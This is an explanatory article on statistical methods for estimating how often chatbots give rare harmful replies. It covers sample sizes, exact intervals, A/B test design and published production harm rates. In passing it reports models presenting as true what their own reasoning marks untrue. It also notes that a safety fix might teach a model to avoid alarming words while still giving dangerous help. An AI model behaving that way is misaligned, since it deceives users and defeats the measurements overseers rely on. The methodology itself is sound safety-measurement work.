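# Estimating rates of rare harmful outputs from online experiments and sparse user feedback

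## Defining the rate and knowing how small it is

A chatbot's harmful-output rate is the share of its replies, in ordinary use, that break a stated definition of harm. Researchers also call it prevalence, a term from epidemiology, and usually give it per 100,000 turns. A turn is one reply by the model, and a conversation has one or more turns. Developers want to know the rate so they can tell how much harm a released product does and whether a safety change has worked. The rate is hard to estimate because it is tiny for many of the worst harms. Tests on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies can show that a model is capable of giving one, but not how often real users get one.

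In an invented example, a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, and a safety change (an intervention) cuts the rate to 2.5. Some measured rates are very close to these.

The natural way to test whether the intervention works is an online experiment, or A/B test. The developer randomly assigns live users to the old version or the new one over the same period. Each version and its users form an arm. If each arm produces 100,000 turns, the developer should expect about five harmful replies in the old arm and two or three in the new one.

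A grader labels each turn as harmful or not under a written rule. It can be a language model, a simpler classifier or a person. In this experiment, a perfect grader would read 200,000 replies to find seven or eight harmful ones, and a real grader's false alarms could easily outnumber those.

Explicit feedback, meaning the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and abuse reports that users choose to give, may be easier to collect, but it rarely falls on a harmful reply. Suppose one reply in 20,000 is harmful and users rate one reply in 200, whether or not it is harmful. They would then rate a harmful reply about once in every 4 million turns.

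Chance is the other obstacle. Five harmful replies in 100,000 turns do not fix the rate at 5. A 95% confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000, so the rate that the intervention is supposed to achieve lies comfortably inside it. Fifty harmful replies in a million turns give the same estimate with a much tighter range, from 3.7 to 6.6. (Both ranges treat turns as independent, which turns from one user are not quite.)

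Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. With 100,000 turns in each arm, the power to detect the halving is about 15% by the usual normal approximation, and lower under tests suited to such small counts. A developer who ran this experiment would probably get an inconclusive result, which would not show that the intervention has no effect.

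### Five harmful replies out of what?

Suppose a log holds 100,000 turns from 20,000 conversations with 4,000 users, and five of the replies are harmful. Three of them came in a single conversation with a user who kept pushing, and the other two came in separate conversations with a second user.

| Denominator | Harmful | Total | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5 | 100,000 | 5 |
| Conversations with at least one harmful turn | 3 | 20,000 | 15 |
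| Users with at least one harmful turn | 2 | 4,000 | 50 |

All of these rates are correct, but the same intervention can affect them quite differently. If the developer makes the chatbot end a conversation after its first harmful reply, the pushy user gets one such reply instead of three. The rate per turn falls by about 40%, while the rates per conversation and per user stay the same. The rate per user also depends on the length of the log, so it means little unless the period is stated. More users will have received at least one harmful reply over a month than over a day, even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

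The way an analyst draws a sample can also change the denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes sampling past conversations uniformly and regenerating the last reply of each, then gives results per 100,000 conversation turns. If that means one reply per conversation, long conversations get too little weight in the per-turn rate. Suppose half of all conversations have one turn and half have nine, and harm occurs only in the long ones, equally often on every turn. Long conversations then contain 90% of turns but supply only half of the sampled replies, so the sample would show five-ninths of the true rate per turn.

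Social media platforms often count views instead. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content that breaks a given policy:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. Weighting by views matters because a post can reach a huge audience or nobody. Suppose one of 1,000 posts is bad and the posts have 100,000 views in total. The per-post rate is 1 in 1,000 however many views the bad post received, but the exposure-weighted rate is 5 per 100,000 if it received five views and 5,000 per 100,000 if it received 5,000. A reply in a private chat normally has one reader, so weighting by views gives nearly the same rate as counting turns.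 The two rates can differ when a chatbot answers in a group or on a public page.

### How high, below a limit, or lower than before

People who ask for "the rate" may want to know how high it is, whether it stays below some limit, or whether one version of the product has a lower rate than another. Answering these questions takes different amounts of data.

For the level, precision depends directly on the number of harmful replies found and only indirectly on the number of turns read. With k harmful replies, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate to either side. An interval of plus or minus 20% takes about 96 harmful replies, which means reading about 1.9 million turns if the rate is 5 per 100,000. At the same rate, plus or minus 50% takes only about 15 harmful replies, or some 300,000 turns.

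Checking a rate against a limit can take less data. Say the developer has promised to stay below 10 per 100,000 and the true rate is 5 per 100,000. About 260,000 turns then give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit, with a 2.5% risk of wrongly clearing a product whose rate is exactly at the limit. If the promise was 6 per 100,000, achieving the same chance and risk would take around 4.5 million turns. The number of turns needed depends on the gap between the limit and the true rate, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

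In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) audited a sample of about 700,000 conversations to find out whether a new model showed any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. They assumed that the audit would catch any new type that appeared in the sample at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown types brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The audit found nothing new, which puts an upper limit of roughly 3 per 100,000 on the rate of each untracked type, but only if the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is limited, since the method would have found one earlier misbehaviour in a retrospective test, and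 that misbehaviour was fairly common.

In a comparison of two versions, chance affects the counts in both arms, and in the running example the difference to detect is only 2.5 per 100,000. An 80% chance of detecting the halving requires roughly 940,000 turns in each arm, or about 1.9 million in all, which is as many as it takes to measure the level to within 20%. However, a comparison can be accurate despite errors that would make an estimate of the level wrong. If a grader misses half of the harmful replies in both arms, the measured rate will still halve, although the result will rest on fewer cases. The same grader would put the level at 2.5 per 100,000 when it is really 5, and a product that is over its limit might pass.

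### Published rates

Williams and colleagues also provide some of the best public figures on how small these rates are. They mainly wanted to forecast a model's behaviour before release by replaying old conversations, but they then measured its behaviour after release. The rates below are for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of ChatGPT's model that reasons before it answers, in conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026.

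| Category | What counts | Per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes | 4.6 |
| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent crime | 15.9 |
| Hate | Abusive or violent content aimed at protected classes | 39.0 |
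| Harassment | Other abusive or threatening content aimed at people | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | Sexual content that the policy disallows | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 322.3 |

These are rates of labels assigned by a grader, itself a GPT-5 Thinking model, which applied a written rule to each sampled reply. Every figure therefore includes the grader's errors. The labels also don't record severity within a category. A reply can break the policy on sexual content without hurting anyone, while a single bad answer about suicide may contribute to a death.

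Williams and colleagues' figures cover only consumer users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, employees, the coding product Codex, API access, and any conversation with an attached file. People with something to hide may prefer Temporary Chats, which would make the true rates higher, but this can't be checked from the published data.

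Sampling error also matters for the lowest rates in the table. If the self-harm figure is based on all of the roughly 700,000 conversations, it represents about 26 replies, and its 95% interval is 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The interval for extremism is 3.1 to 6.5, and the two overlap too much to conclude from these data that extremism is more common. Sexual content, with about 770 replies, has an interval of 102 to 118, which is much narrower relative to its rate.

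Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives the model) may explain part of this. Anyone comparing last month's rate with this month's can easily mistake drift for the effect of an intervention, which is why the arms of an online experiment run at the same time.

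Most published safety scores measure how often a model fails on prompts that developers chose because earlier models had failed on them, not how often it fails in production. GPT-5.4 Thinking gave an unsafe answer to 16.9% of such prompts in the violence category, more than a thousand times its production rate for violence of 13.7 per 100,000, or 0.0137%. Rescaling the test scores wouldn't give the production rates either, because the model failed on none of the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it produced such content in 11.4 of every 100,000 real turns.

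The newer figures are forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. It predicted a rate of about 70 per 100,000 for disallowed sexual content, up from 50 for GPT-5.5, and about 20 for disallowed mental health responses, down from 30. It isn't safe to compare these forecasts with the measured rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would suggest that harassment fell sevenfold and disallowed mental health responses quadrupled. OpenAI notes that its policies and graders change over time, and it had significantly altered its simulation method since the previous system card. Its comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 is much easier to trust than any comparison across documents because both models went through the same simulation.

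For its next flagship model, OpenAI returned to measuring harmful content in chat with difficult prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores on these prompts, with a warning that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also includes a simulation of the company's internal coding work.

### From a rate to a number of replies

Even a rate of 5 per 100,000 produces many harmful replies when traffic is heavy. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 2.627 billion messages a day from users on consumer plans in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before. If each message gets one reply, the harm in the running example would occur about 131,000 times a day, and the intervention would prevent about 66,000 of those cases. At the rates in the table, the same traffic would include about 97,000 unsafe replies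 on self-harm and 2.9 million pieces of disallowed sexual content a day.

Those last two products are only illustrations, because they apply one reasoning model's rate to everything. OpenAI indicated in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 that the vast majority of usage runs on the lowest reasoning settings, where the rates may well differ.

Traffic has grown since. Later in the summer of 2025 it passed 3 billion messages a day, business plans included, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr (*OpenAI*), which cited CNBC. More recent figures are for users rather than messages. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put weekly users at 1.2 billion in a November 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*). In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If that average still holds, users now send around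 4.4 billion messages a day. The average may have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, although a large influx of new users pulls the average down.

This volume does not make the harmful replies easier to find. If self-harm failures occurred at the rate in the table, a grader who read 10,000 random replies from the June 2025 traffic would have about a 70% chance of seeing none of the day's 97,000 failures.

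## Calculating how many turns an experiment needs

A short formula that works for any pair of rates gives the 940,000 turns per arm required in the running example. It assumes that turns are independent and that every label is correct. Live traffic doesn't quite meet either condition, which usually raises the number of turns needed, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

### From two rates to a sample size

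Call the harmful-output rate p₁ in the old arm and p₂ in the new one, and give each arm n turns. The analyst estimates both rates from the labels and subtracts one from the other. If the developer could repeat the experiment many times, this difference would vary by chance, with a standard deviation (its standard error) of

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] ≈ √[(p₁ + p₂)/n]

The simpler form on the right works because 1 − p is almost exactly 1 when the harm is rare.

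A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

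n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². It depends only on the error risks the developer accepts, here a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally harmful and a 20% chance of missing the difference if it exists. Reducing the chance of a miss to 10% (90% power) raises it to 10.5. The standard formula, given in Zhou, Lu and Shallah's *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (2023), also multiplies by 1 minus the average of the two rates, which makes no practical difference here.

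In the running example, p₁ + p₂ is 0.000075 and p₁ − p₂ is 0.000025. Dividing the sum by the square of the difference gives 120,000, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 940,000 turns per arm.

Many experimenters use the shortcut n = 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of turns per arm, σ² is the variance of a single observation and δ is the difference to detect. Liu (2023), in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*, derives it by assuming that both arms have about the same variance. That assumption fails when an intervention halves the rate of a rare harm, because the variance of a rare event is nearly equal to its rate and so halves too. Using the old arm's variance would give 1.28 million turns per arm, over a third more than necessary.

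The formula also assumes arms of equal size. If a cautious developer gives the new version only 10% of the traffic, detecting the halving would take about 3.8 million turns in total instead of 1.9 million, and the small arm would still have only about ten harmful turns.

### Counting harmful turns instead

Multiplying n by p₁ gives the number of harmful turns to expect in the old arm. If R is the ratio p₂/p₁, this number is

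7.85 × (1 + R) / (1 − R)²

To detect a halving of the harm rate, the developer needs about 47 harmful turns in the old arm and 24 in the new one, whether the harm is common or very rare. The base rate only determines how much traffic it takes to find them.

| Reduction | Harmful turns, old arm | Harmful turns, new arm | Turns per arm at 5 per 100,000 | Turns per arm at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
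| 75% | 17 | 4 | 350,000 | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 940,000 | 4.7 million |
| 30% | 148 | 104 | 3.0 million | 15 million |
| 20% | 353 | 283 | 7.1 million | 35 million |
| 10% | 1,491 | 1,342 | 30 million | 149 million |

At the rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking, detecting a halving of disallowed sexual content (110.2 per 100,000) would take about 43,000 turns per arm, while detecting a halving of unsafe replies on self-harm (3.7 per 100,000) would take 1.3 million. Whatever the base rate, detecting a 20% reduction takes 7.5 times as many turns as detecting a halving.

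Medical researchers get similar numbers. *The feasibility of pragmatic influenza vaccine randomized controlled real-world trials* calculates how many people a trial would need to show that one flu vaccine prevents 10% more cases than another. With an event rate of 1.5%, its exact calculation gives at least 200,000 people for 80% power. The event formula gives nearly the same answer: 1,491 cases in the control arm, which divided by 0.015 is about 99,400 people per arm, or about 198,800 in total.

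The formula requires a guess at the base rate, and a guess that is too high leaves the experiment with too few turns. Suppose the developer plans for 5 per 100,000 and collects 940,000 turns per arm, but the old version's actual rate is 3 per 100,000. The power to detect a halving is then 58% instead of 80%.

Clinical trials often avoid this by running until they have a fixed number of events. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains that the guessed event rate then doesn't need to be accurate, but nobody knows in advance when the trial will end. The chatbot's developer would run the experiment until the two arms had about 71 harmful turns in total, which would take about 1.6 million turns per arm if the old rate were 3. The stopping rule has to depend only on that total, because stopping when the split between the arms looks good raises the risk of a false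 alarm.

A developer with a fixed amount of traffic can use the formula in reverse to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the experiment would detect with the chosen power. At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, a million turns per arm can detect a reduction of about 49%, and ten million can detect one of about 17%. With 100,000 turns per arm, even a reduction to zero could not be detected with that power. If the new version produced no harmful turns, an exact test would find a significant difference only if the old arm had at least six. The old arm would have five on average, and six or more only 38% of the time.

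### After a run with no harmful turns

A grader who reads many turns and finds nothing harmful has still learned something about the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent turns are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an experiment produces no harmful outputs in n turns, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper 95% confidence bound on the rate. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), or 2.996. With no harmful outputs in 100,000 turns, the bound is 3 per 100,000, which is still above the 2.5 per 100,000 that the intervention in the running example is supposed to achieve. Lowering the bound to one per million takes 3 million turns without a harmful output.

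In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend such an operation based on a single series.

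Another medical case shows that a run with no harmful events may be weak evidence of an improvement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in about 0.15% of patients, so it would have had a 78% chance of causing none in a group that size. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known rate.

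Developers of AI systems can run into the same problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a study of model behaviour in which tools failed at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 test conditions recorded a failure. Each condition had only 50 trials, so the formula (1 − p)ⁿ predicts that about 88 of the 90 would have no failures.

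Requiring a clean run also often fails good products. If the limit is one per million and the true rate is half that, the chance of 3 million clean turns is only 22%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) finds the same 22% in a test with a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.5%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit. Planning for a few harmful turns is more practical. The upper bound is still one per million if the grader finds one harmful turn in 4.7 million turns, or two in 6.3 million.

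The upper bound is a conservative limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with what is already known. For a new version of a chatbot, the previous version's rate is an obvious starting point. I would still want the plain bound beside any such estimate, because the prior knowledge may come from the team that built the safety change.

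### Intervals around small counts

The normal approximation behind the sample-size formula treats chance variation in a count as symmetrical, which is reasonable for a count of 47 but poor for a count of 5. A count of 5 can easily double but can't fall below zero. The Wald interval, the simplest interval that uses the approximation, is k ± 1.96√k for k harmful turns.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the probability of each possible count instead. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more harmful turns would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. The Wilson interval is still an approximation, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate, which makes it far more accurate for small counts.

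| Harmful turns in 100,000 | Wald | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 2.1 to 11.7 |
| 50 | 36 to 64 | 37 to 66 | 38 to 66 |

(The exact upper limit for zero is 3.7 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.)

When a sample contains no harmful turns, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, gives the same interval.

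Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider exact intervals wider than necessary.

This warning can still apply to a developer with 100,000 turns, because for a rare harm the number of harmful turns matters more than the total number of turns. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated that at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the Wald interval contains the true rate 93.3% of the time with 1.5 million turns (about 15 expected events) and 90.4% of the time with 680,000 turns (about seven expected events). These percentages are the same at rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million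 if the expected number of events is the same.

There is no agreed count above which the approximation is safe. Textbooks often ask for at least 5 or 10 expected events, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found such advice misleading. Liu reports a much stricter rule for online experiments, which requires each group's sample size to be at least 355 times the squared skewness of its data. For a rare harm, this means about 355 harmful turns per arm, or 7.1 million turns in the running example. The rule is probably too strict for comparing two arms of equal size, because subtracting one count from the other cancels much of the skewness.

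McGrath and Burke found that exact intervals need about 40% more data than the others to estimate a rate to within 40%. Their coverage never falls below 95%, so they seem worth the extra data when the claim is about safety. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses them for a model that failed 8 times in 100,000 attempts, which gives a range of 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000.

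Exact methods also work for comparing two arms. Liu says that experimenters almost always use the normal approximation for this because the exact test for one proportion has no straightforward equivalent for two. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), who test at Microsoft whether software updates make cloud servers fail more often, describe a simple equivalent for rare events in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*. If two arms of equal size have the same rate, each harmful turn is equally likely to come from either arm. The analyst can therefore treat the harmful turns as tosses of a fair coin and calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

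This test needs slightly more data than the formula suggests. Its power to detect a halving is about 76% if the developer stops at a total of 71 harmful turns, and about 83% at 74. Power rises in jumps because counts are whole numbers. Where no formula fits the design, the developer can simulate the experiment thousands of times and count how often the test detects the effect. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) takes this approach for a newsletter, and stresses that the result is only as reliable as the model of user behaviour used in the simulation.

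### What an underpowered experiment reports

Suppose the developer stops at 200,000 turns per arm. The old arm should have about ten harmful turns and the new one about five. If the versions were equally harmful, 15 harmful turns would have a 3.5% chance of splitting 12 to 3 or wider, and a 12% chance of splitting 11 to 4 or wider. A 12 to 3 split is therefore significant, but an 11 to 4 split is not.

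If the intervention halves the rate, each harmful turn has a one-in-three chance of coming from the new arm. With 15 harmful turns, a split of at least 12 to 3 in favor of the new arm then occurs 21% of the time. Allowing for other totals, the power is a little under 20%.

Significant results from this experiment also mislead, because they overstate the reduction. With 15 harmful turns, the smallest significant split is 12 to 3, a reduction of 75%, when the true reduction is 50%. The average reduction among significant results is about 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the factor by which a significant estimate overstates the true effect. Here the average gap between the arms in significant results is ten harmful turns when it should be five, so the ratio is 2. Gelman and Carlin also describe Type S errors, in which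 a significant result has the wrong sign. These make up only about 1 in 700 significant results here, but they become common when the true effect is tiny.

Online experimenters call this problem the winner's curse, and it can easily spoil the next experiment too. A developer who believes the intervention achieved a 75% reduction would plan a follow-up with 350,000 turns per arm, which has only about a 40% chance of detecting the true 50% reduction. The developer might then drop an intervention that works.

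The other 80% of experiments find no significant difference, which does not show that the change is safe, though people sometimes read it that way. Suppose the split is 8 in the old arm and 7 in the new one. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.27 to 2.8, so the change may have cut the harm by 73% or nearly tripled it. An experiment of this size would miss a true doubling of the rate more than half the time.

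*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It tested how a description of the user's current state, such as their level of focus, affects a language model's replies. Six of 72 replies failed a basic safety check in one condition, against one of 72 in the other. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but its 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 15.7. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues sensibly flagged the imbalance for follow-up instead of declaring the conditions equally safe.

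### Ruling out a rise

Often a developer only wants to know that a faster or cheaper version doesn't increase harm. No experiment can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the developer sets a margin, the largest increase they would accept, and uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a larger one. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by the full margin, and a small experiment will usually have too little data to reject that assumption.

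The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. If each arm has E harmful turns, the standard error of this logarithm is about √(2/E). With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the distance from no change to the margin must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. For a margin M, such as 1.2 for a 20% rise, this gives

E = 2 × 2.487² / (ln M)²

If the true rates in both arms are the same, ruling out a 20% rise takes about 370 harmful turns per arm, or 7.4 million turns per arm at a rate of 5 per 100,000. At the same rate, ruling out a 50% rise takes about 75 harmful turns per arm, or 1.5 million turns, and ruling out a doubling takes 26, or about 510,000 turns. Some developers will prefer a one-sided 2.5% test, which is as strict as the usual two-sided 5% test. Ruling out a 20% rise then takes 9.4 million turns per arm.

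These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the versions are equally harmful. If the new version reduces the harm by 10%, ruling out a 20% rise takes 3.2 million turns per arm. If it increases the harm by 10%, which is still within the margin, the same test takes about 31 million.

This assumption can greatly change the number of patients a trial needs. *Estimated oxygen extraction versus dynamic parameters of fluid-responsiveness for perioperative hemodynamic optimization*, a surgical trial protocol, plans for 92 patients per group, with a margin of 10 percentage points and expected complication rates of 28% and 35%. The standard formula gives 92 only if the new treatment has the lower rate. But the protocol lists 35% as the new treatment's rate, and the formula then gives nearly 3,000 patients per group.

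The developer should choose the margin before seeing any data. Expressing it as a percentage can make it look smaller than it is. A 20% rise from 5 harmful replies per 100,000 is one more per 100,000. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that would be about 26,000 more a day.

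## Running the experiment on live users

Both versions in a live experiment have to run over the same period because harm rates drift from week to week, as Williams and colleagues found. At the median, this drift was larger than the change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the change between models was larger. Part of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or some 27,000 a week, and a harm with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in that many replies.

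The rate for violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2, in December and January, to 15.9 under GPT-5.4 in March. The cause is unclear, since the model may have improved or people may have asked for different things.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, borrow an example from the statistician Abraham Wald. To test whether a modified gun is more accurate than the original, one fires both at the same moment, so that wind affects both shots equally. Similarly, if drift multiplies the harm rate in both arms by the same factor, the chance that the next harmful turn comes from the new arm depends only on the traffic split and the ratio of the two rates. Harmful turns can therefore still be treated as coin tosses between equal arms, however much the overall rate changes.

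The traffic split has to stay constant too. Suppose two versions are equally harmful, the product has a million turns a week, and the rate of harmful turns doubles from 4 to 8 per 100,000 in the second week. A cautious developer gives the new version 10% of the traffic in the first week and 50% in the second. The old version ends up with 76 harmful turns in 1.4 million and the new version with 44 in 600,000, so the new version looks 35% worse. Comparing the versions within each week avoids the error.

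### Assigning users instead of turns

Experimenters usually keep each user in the same arm across visits, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. If the developer instead picked a version at random for every turn, the new version would continue conversations that the old one had started, and a harmful reply often grows out of earlier replies. Business products may need larger units than single users, because everyone on one company's contract has to have the same features. Experimenters therefore assign whole contracts, according to Jin and Ba (2022) in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*.

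Turns from one user resemble each other, so 20 turns from one person carry less information than 20 turns from 20 people. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the number of turns needed. If every user contributes m turns, and any two turns from the same user have correlation r, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The running example then needs about 1.8 million turns per arm instead of 940,000, which requires about 92,000 users per arm.

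A correlation of 0.05 is strong for a rare harm. It means that if one of a user's turns is harmful, each of the others has about a 5% chance of being harmful, a thousand times the overall rate. A harmful turn picked at random then belongs to a user who has 1.95 of them on average, which equals the design effect. To estimate the design effect from a log, one can therefore square each user's count of harmful turns, add up the squares, and divide by the total number of harmful turns. If one user received three harmful replies and another received two, the estimate is 13/5, or 2.6, and the five replies give about as much information as two independent ones.

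The experiment needs more turns when some users send many more messages than others. If 90% of users send 10 messages and 10% send 110, the average is still 20, but at the same correlation the design effect is 4.2 and each arm needs about 4 million turns.

One determined person can even reverse the result. Suppose the control arm would otherwise end with 47 harmful turns and the new arm with 24, but a user in the new arm spends the week trying to break the safeguards and gets 30 more. The counts become 47 and 54, so a change that roughly halves the harm seems to increase it. Counting each user at most once prevents this, but the experiment then measures how many users the harm reaches, which some useful interventions don't affect.

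In *Variance Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments*, Liou and Taylor instead weight users by how variable their past behaviour was. That makes experiments more sensitive, but it seems risky here if the most variable users also receive most of the harm.

A product with plenty of traffic can avoid most of the design effect. If each arm has 100 million turns and the grader reads a random million of them, few users contribute more than one labelled turn, and the design effect falls from 1.95 to about 1.01. ChatGPT handled about 1.8 million turns per minute in June 2025. A developer of that size is limited far more by how many turns the grader can read than by how many are available, so it makes sense to spread the labels over as many users as possible.

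### When the number of turns changes

If the developer assigns users but measures harm per turn, the rate is a ratio metric, harmful turns per user divided by turns per user. Analysts usually calculate its variance with the delta method, which Baweja, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) set out in *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments*. The method combines the variances of the numerator and denominator with their covariance. For a rare harm, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the numerator.

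A rate can still mislead if the change being tested affects its denominator. Jin and Ba describe a bad change that drives users away yet raises revenue per user, because the people who stay are the most active. A chatbot's harm rate can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the new version asks more clarifying questions and so produces 1.2 million turns, compared with 1 million for the old one. If both arms have 50 harmful turns, the rate falls from 5 to 4.2 per 100,000, although users receive just as much harm as before. The developer can catch this by also comparing the arms on harmful turns per assigned user and total turns per assigned user.

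### Using earlier data to reduce noise

Experimenters can sometimes get a more precise answer from the same number of users. The best-known method is CUPED, which Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*. It corrects the difference between the arms for any difference that existed before the experiment began:

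adjusted difference = observed difference − θ × earlier difference

Because the developer assigned users at random, the earlier difference is due to chance and averages zero, so subtracting a multiple of it adds no bias. With the best choice of θ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two differences. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.2 removes only 4%.

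CUPED usually removes little variance when nearly every user has zero events. In the running example, a user with 20 turns has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a harmful reply. Even if 10% of the users who received one before the experiment received another during it, a hundred times the usual chance, the correlation between the two periods would be only about 0.1, and CUPED would remove 1% of the variance. If half of them received another, it would remove 25%, so the method may be worth trying when a small, persistent group accounts for most of the harm. The grader would also have to label the turns from before the experiment.

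Airbnb has a milder version of this problem because few visitors book. Deng, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Reduction Using In-Experiment Data*, report that CUPED reduced the variance of Airbnb's booking metric by only about 5%, and a machine-learning version with many more inputs by about 15%. Using data from the experiment itself, they reduced the variance by 57%, and by as much as 84% when they capped large values. They trained a model to predict bookings from how guests looked at listings, for example whether they opened the reviews or checked the calendar, and compared the arms on these predictions instead of on bookings. In 32 past experiments with a significant effect on bookings, the predictions always moved in the same direction as bookings.

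A chatbot developer could similarly compare the average predicted risk of the replies in each arm. This works only if the intervention affects harm entirely through the features that the prediction uses. A safety change might teach the model to avoid alarming words while still giving dangerous help, and predicted risk would then fall further than actual harm. Airbnb was able to check its predictions against experiments with at least 4 million users each, but a chatbot developer is unlikely to have many past experiments that measured a change in a rare harm accurately enough to do the same.

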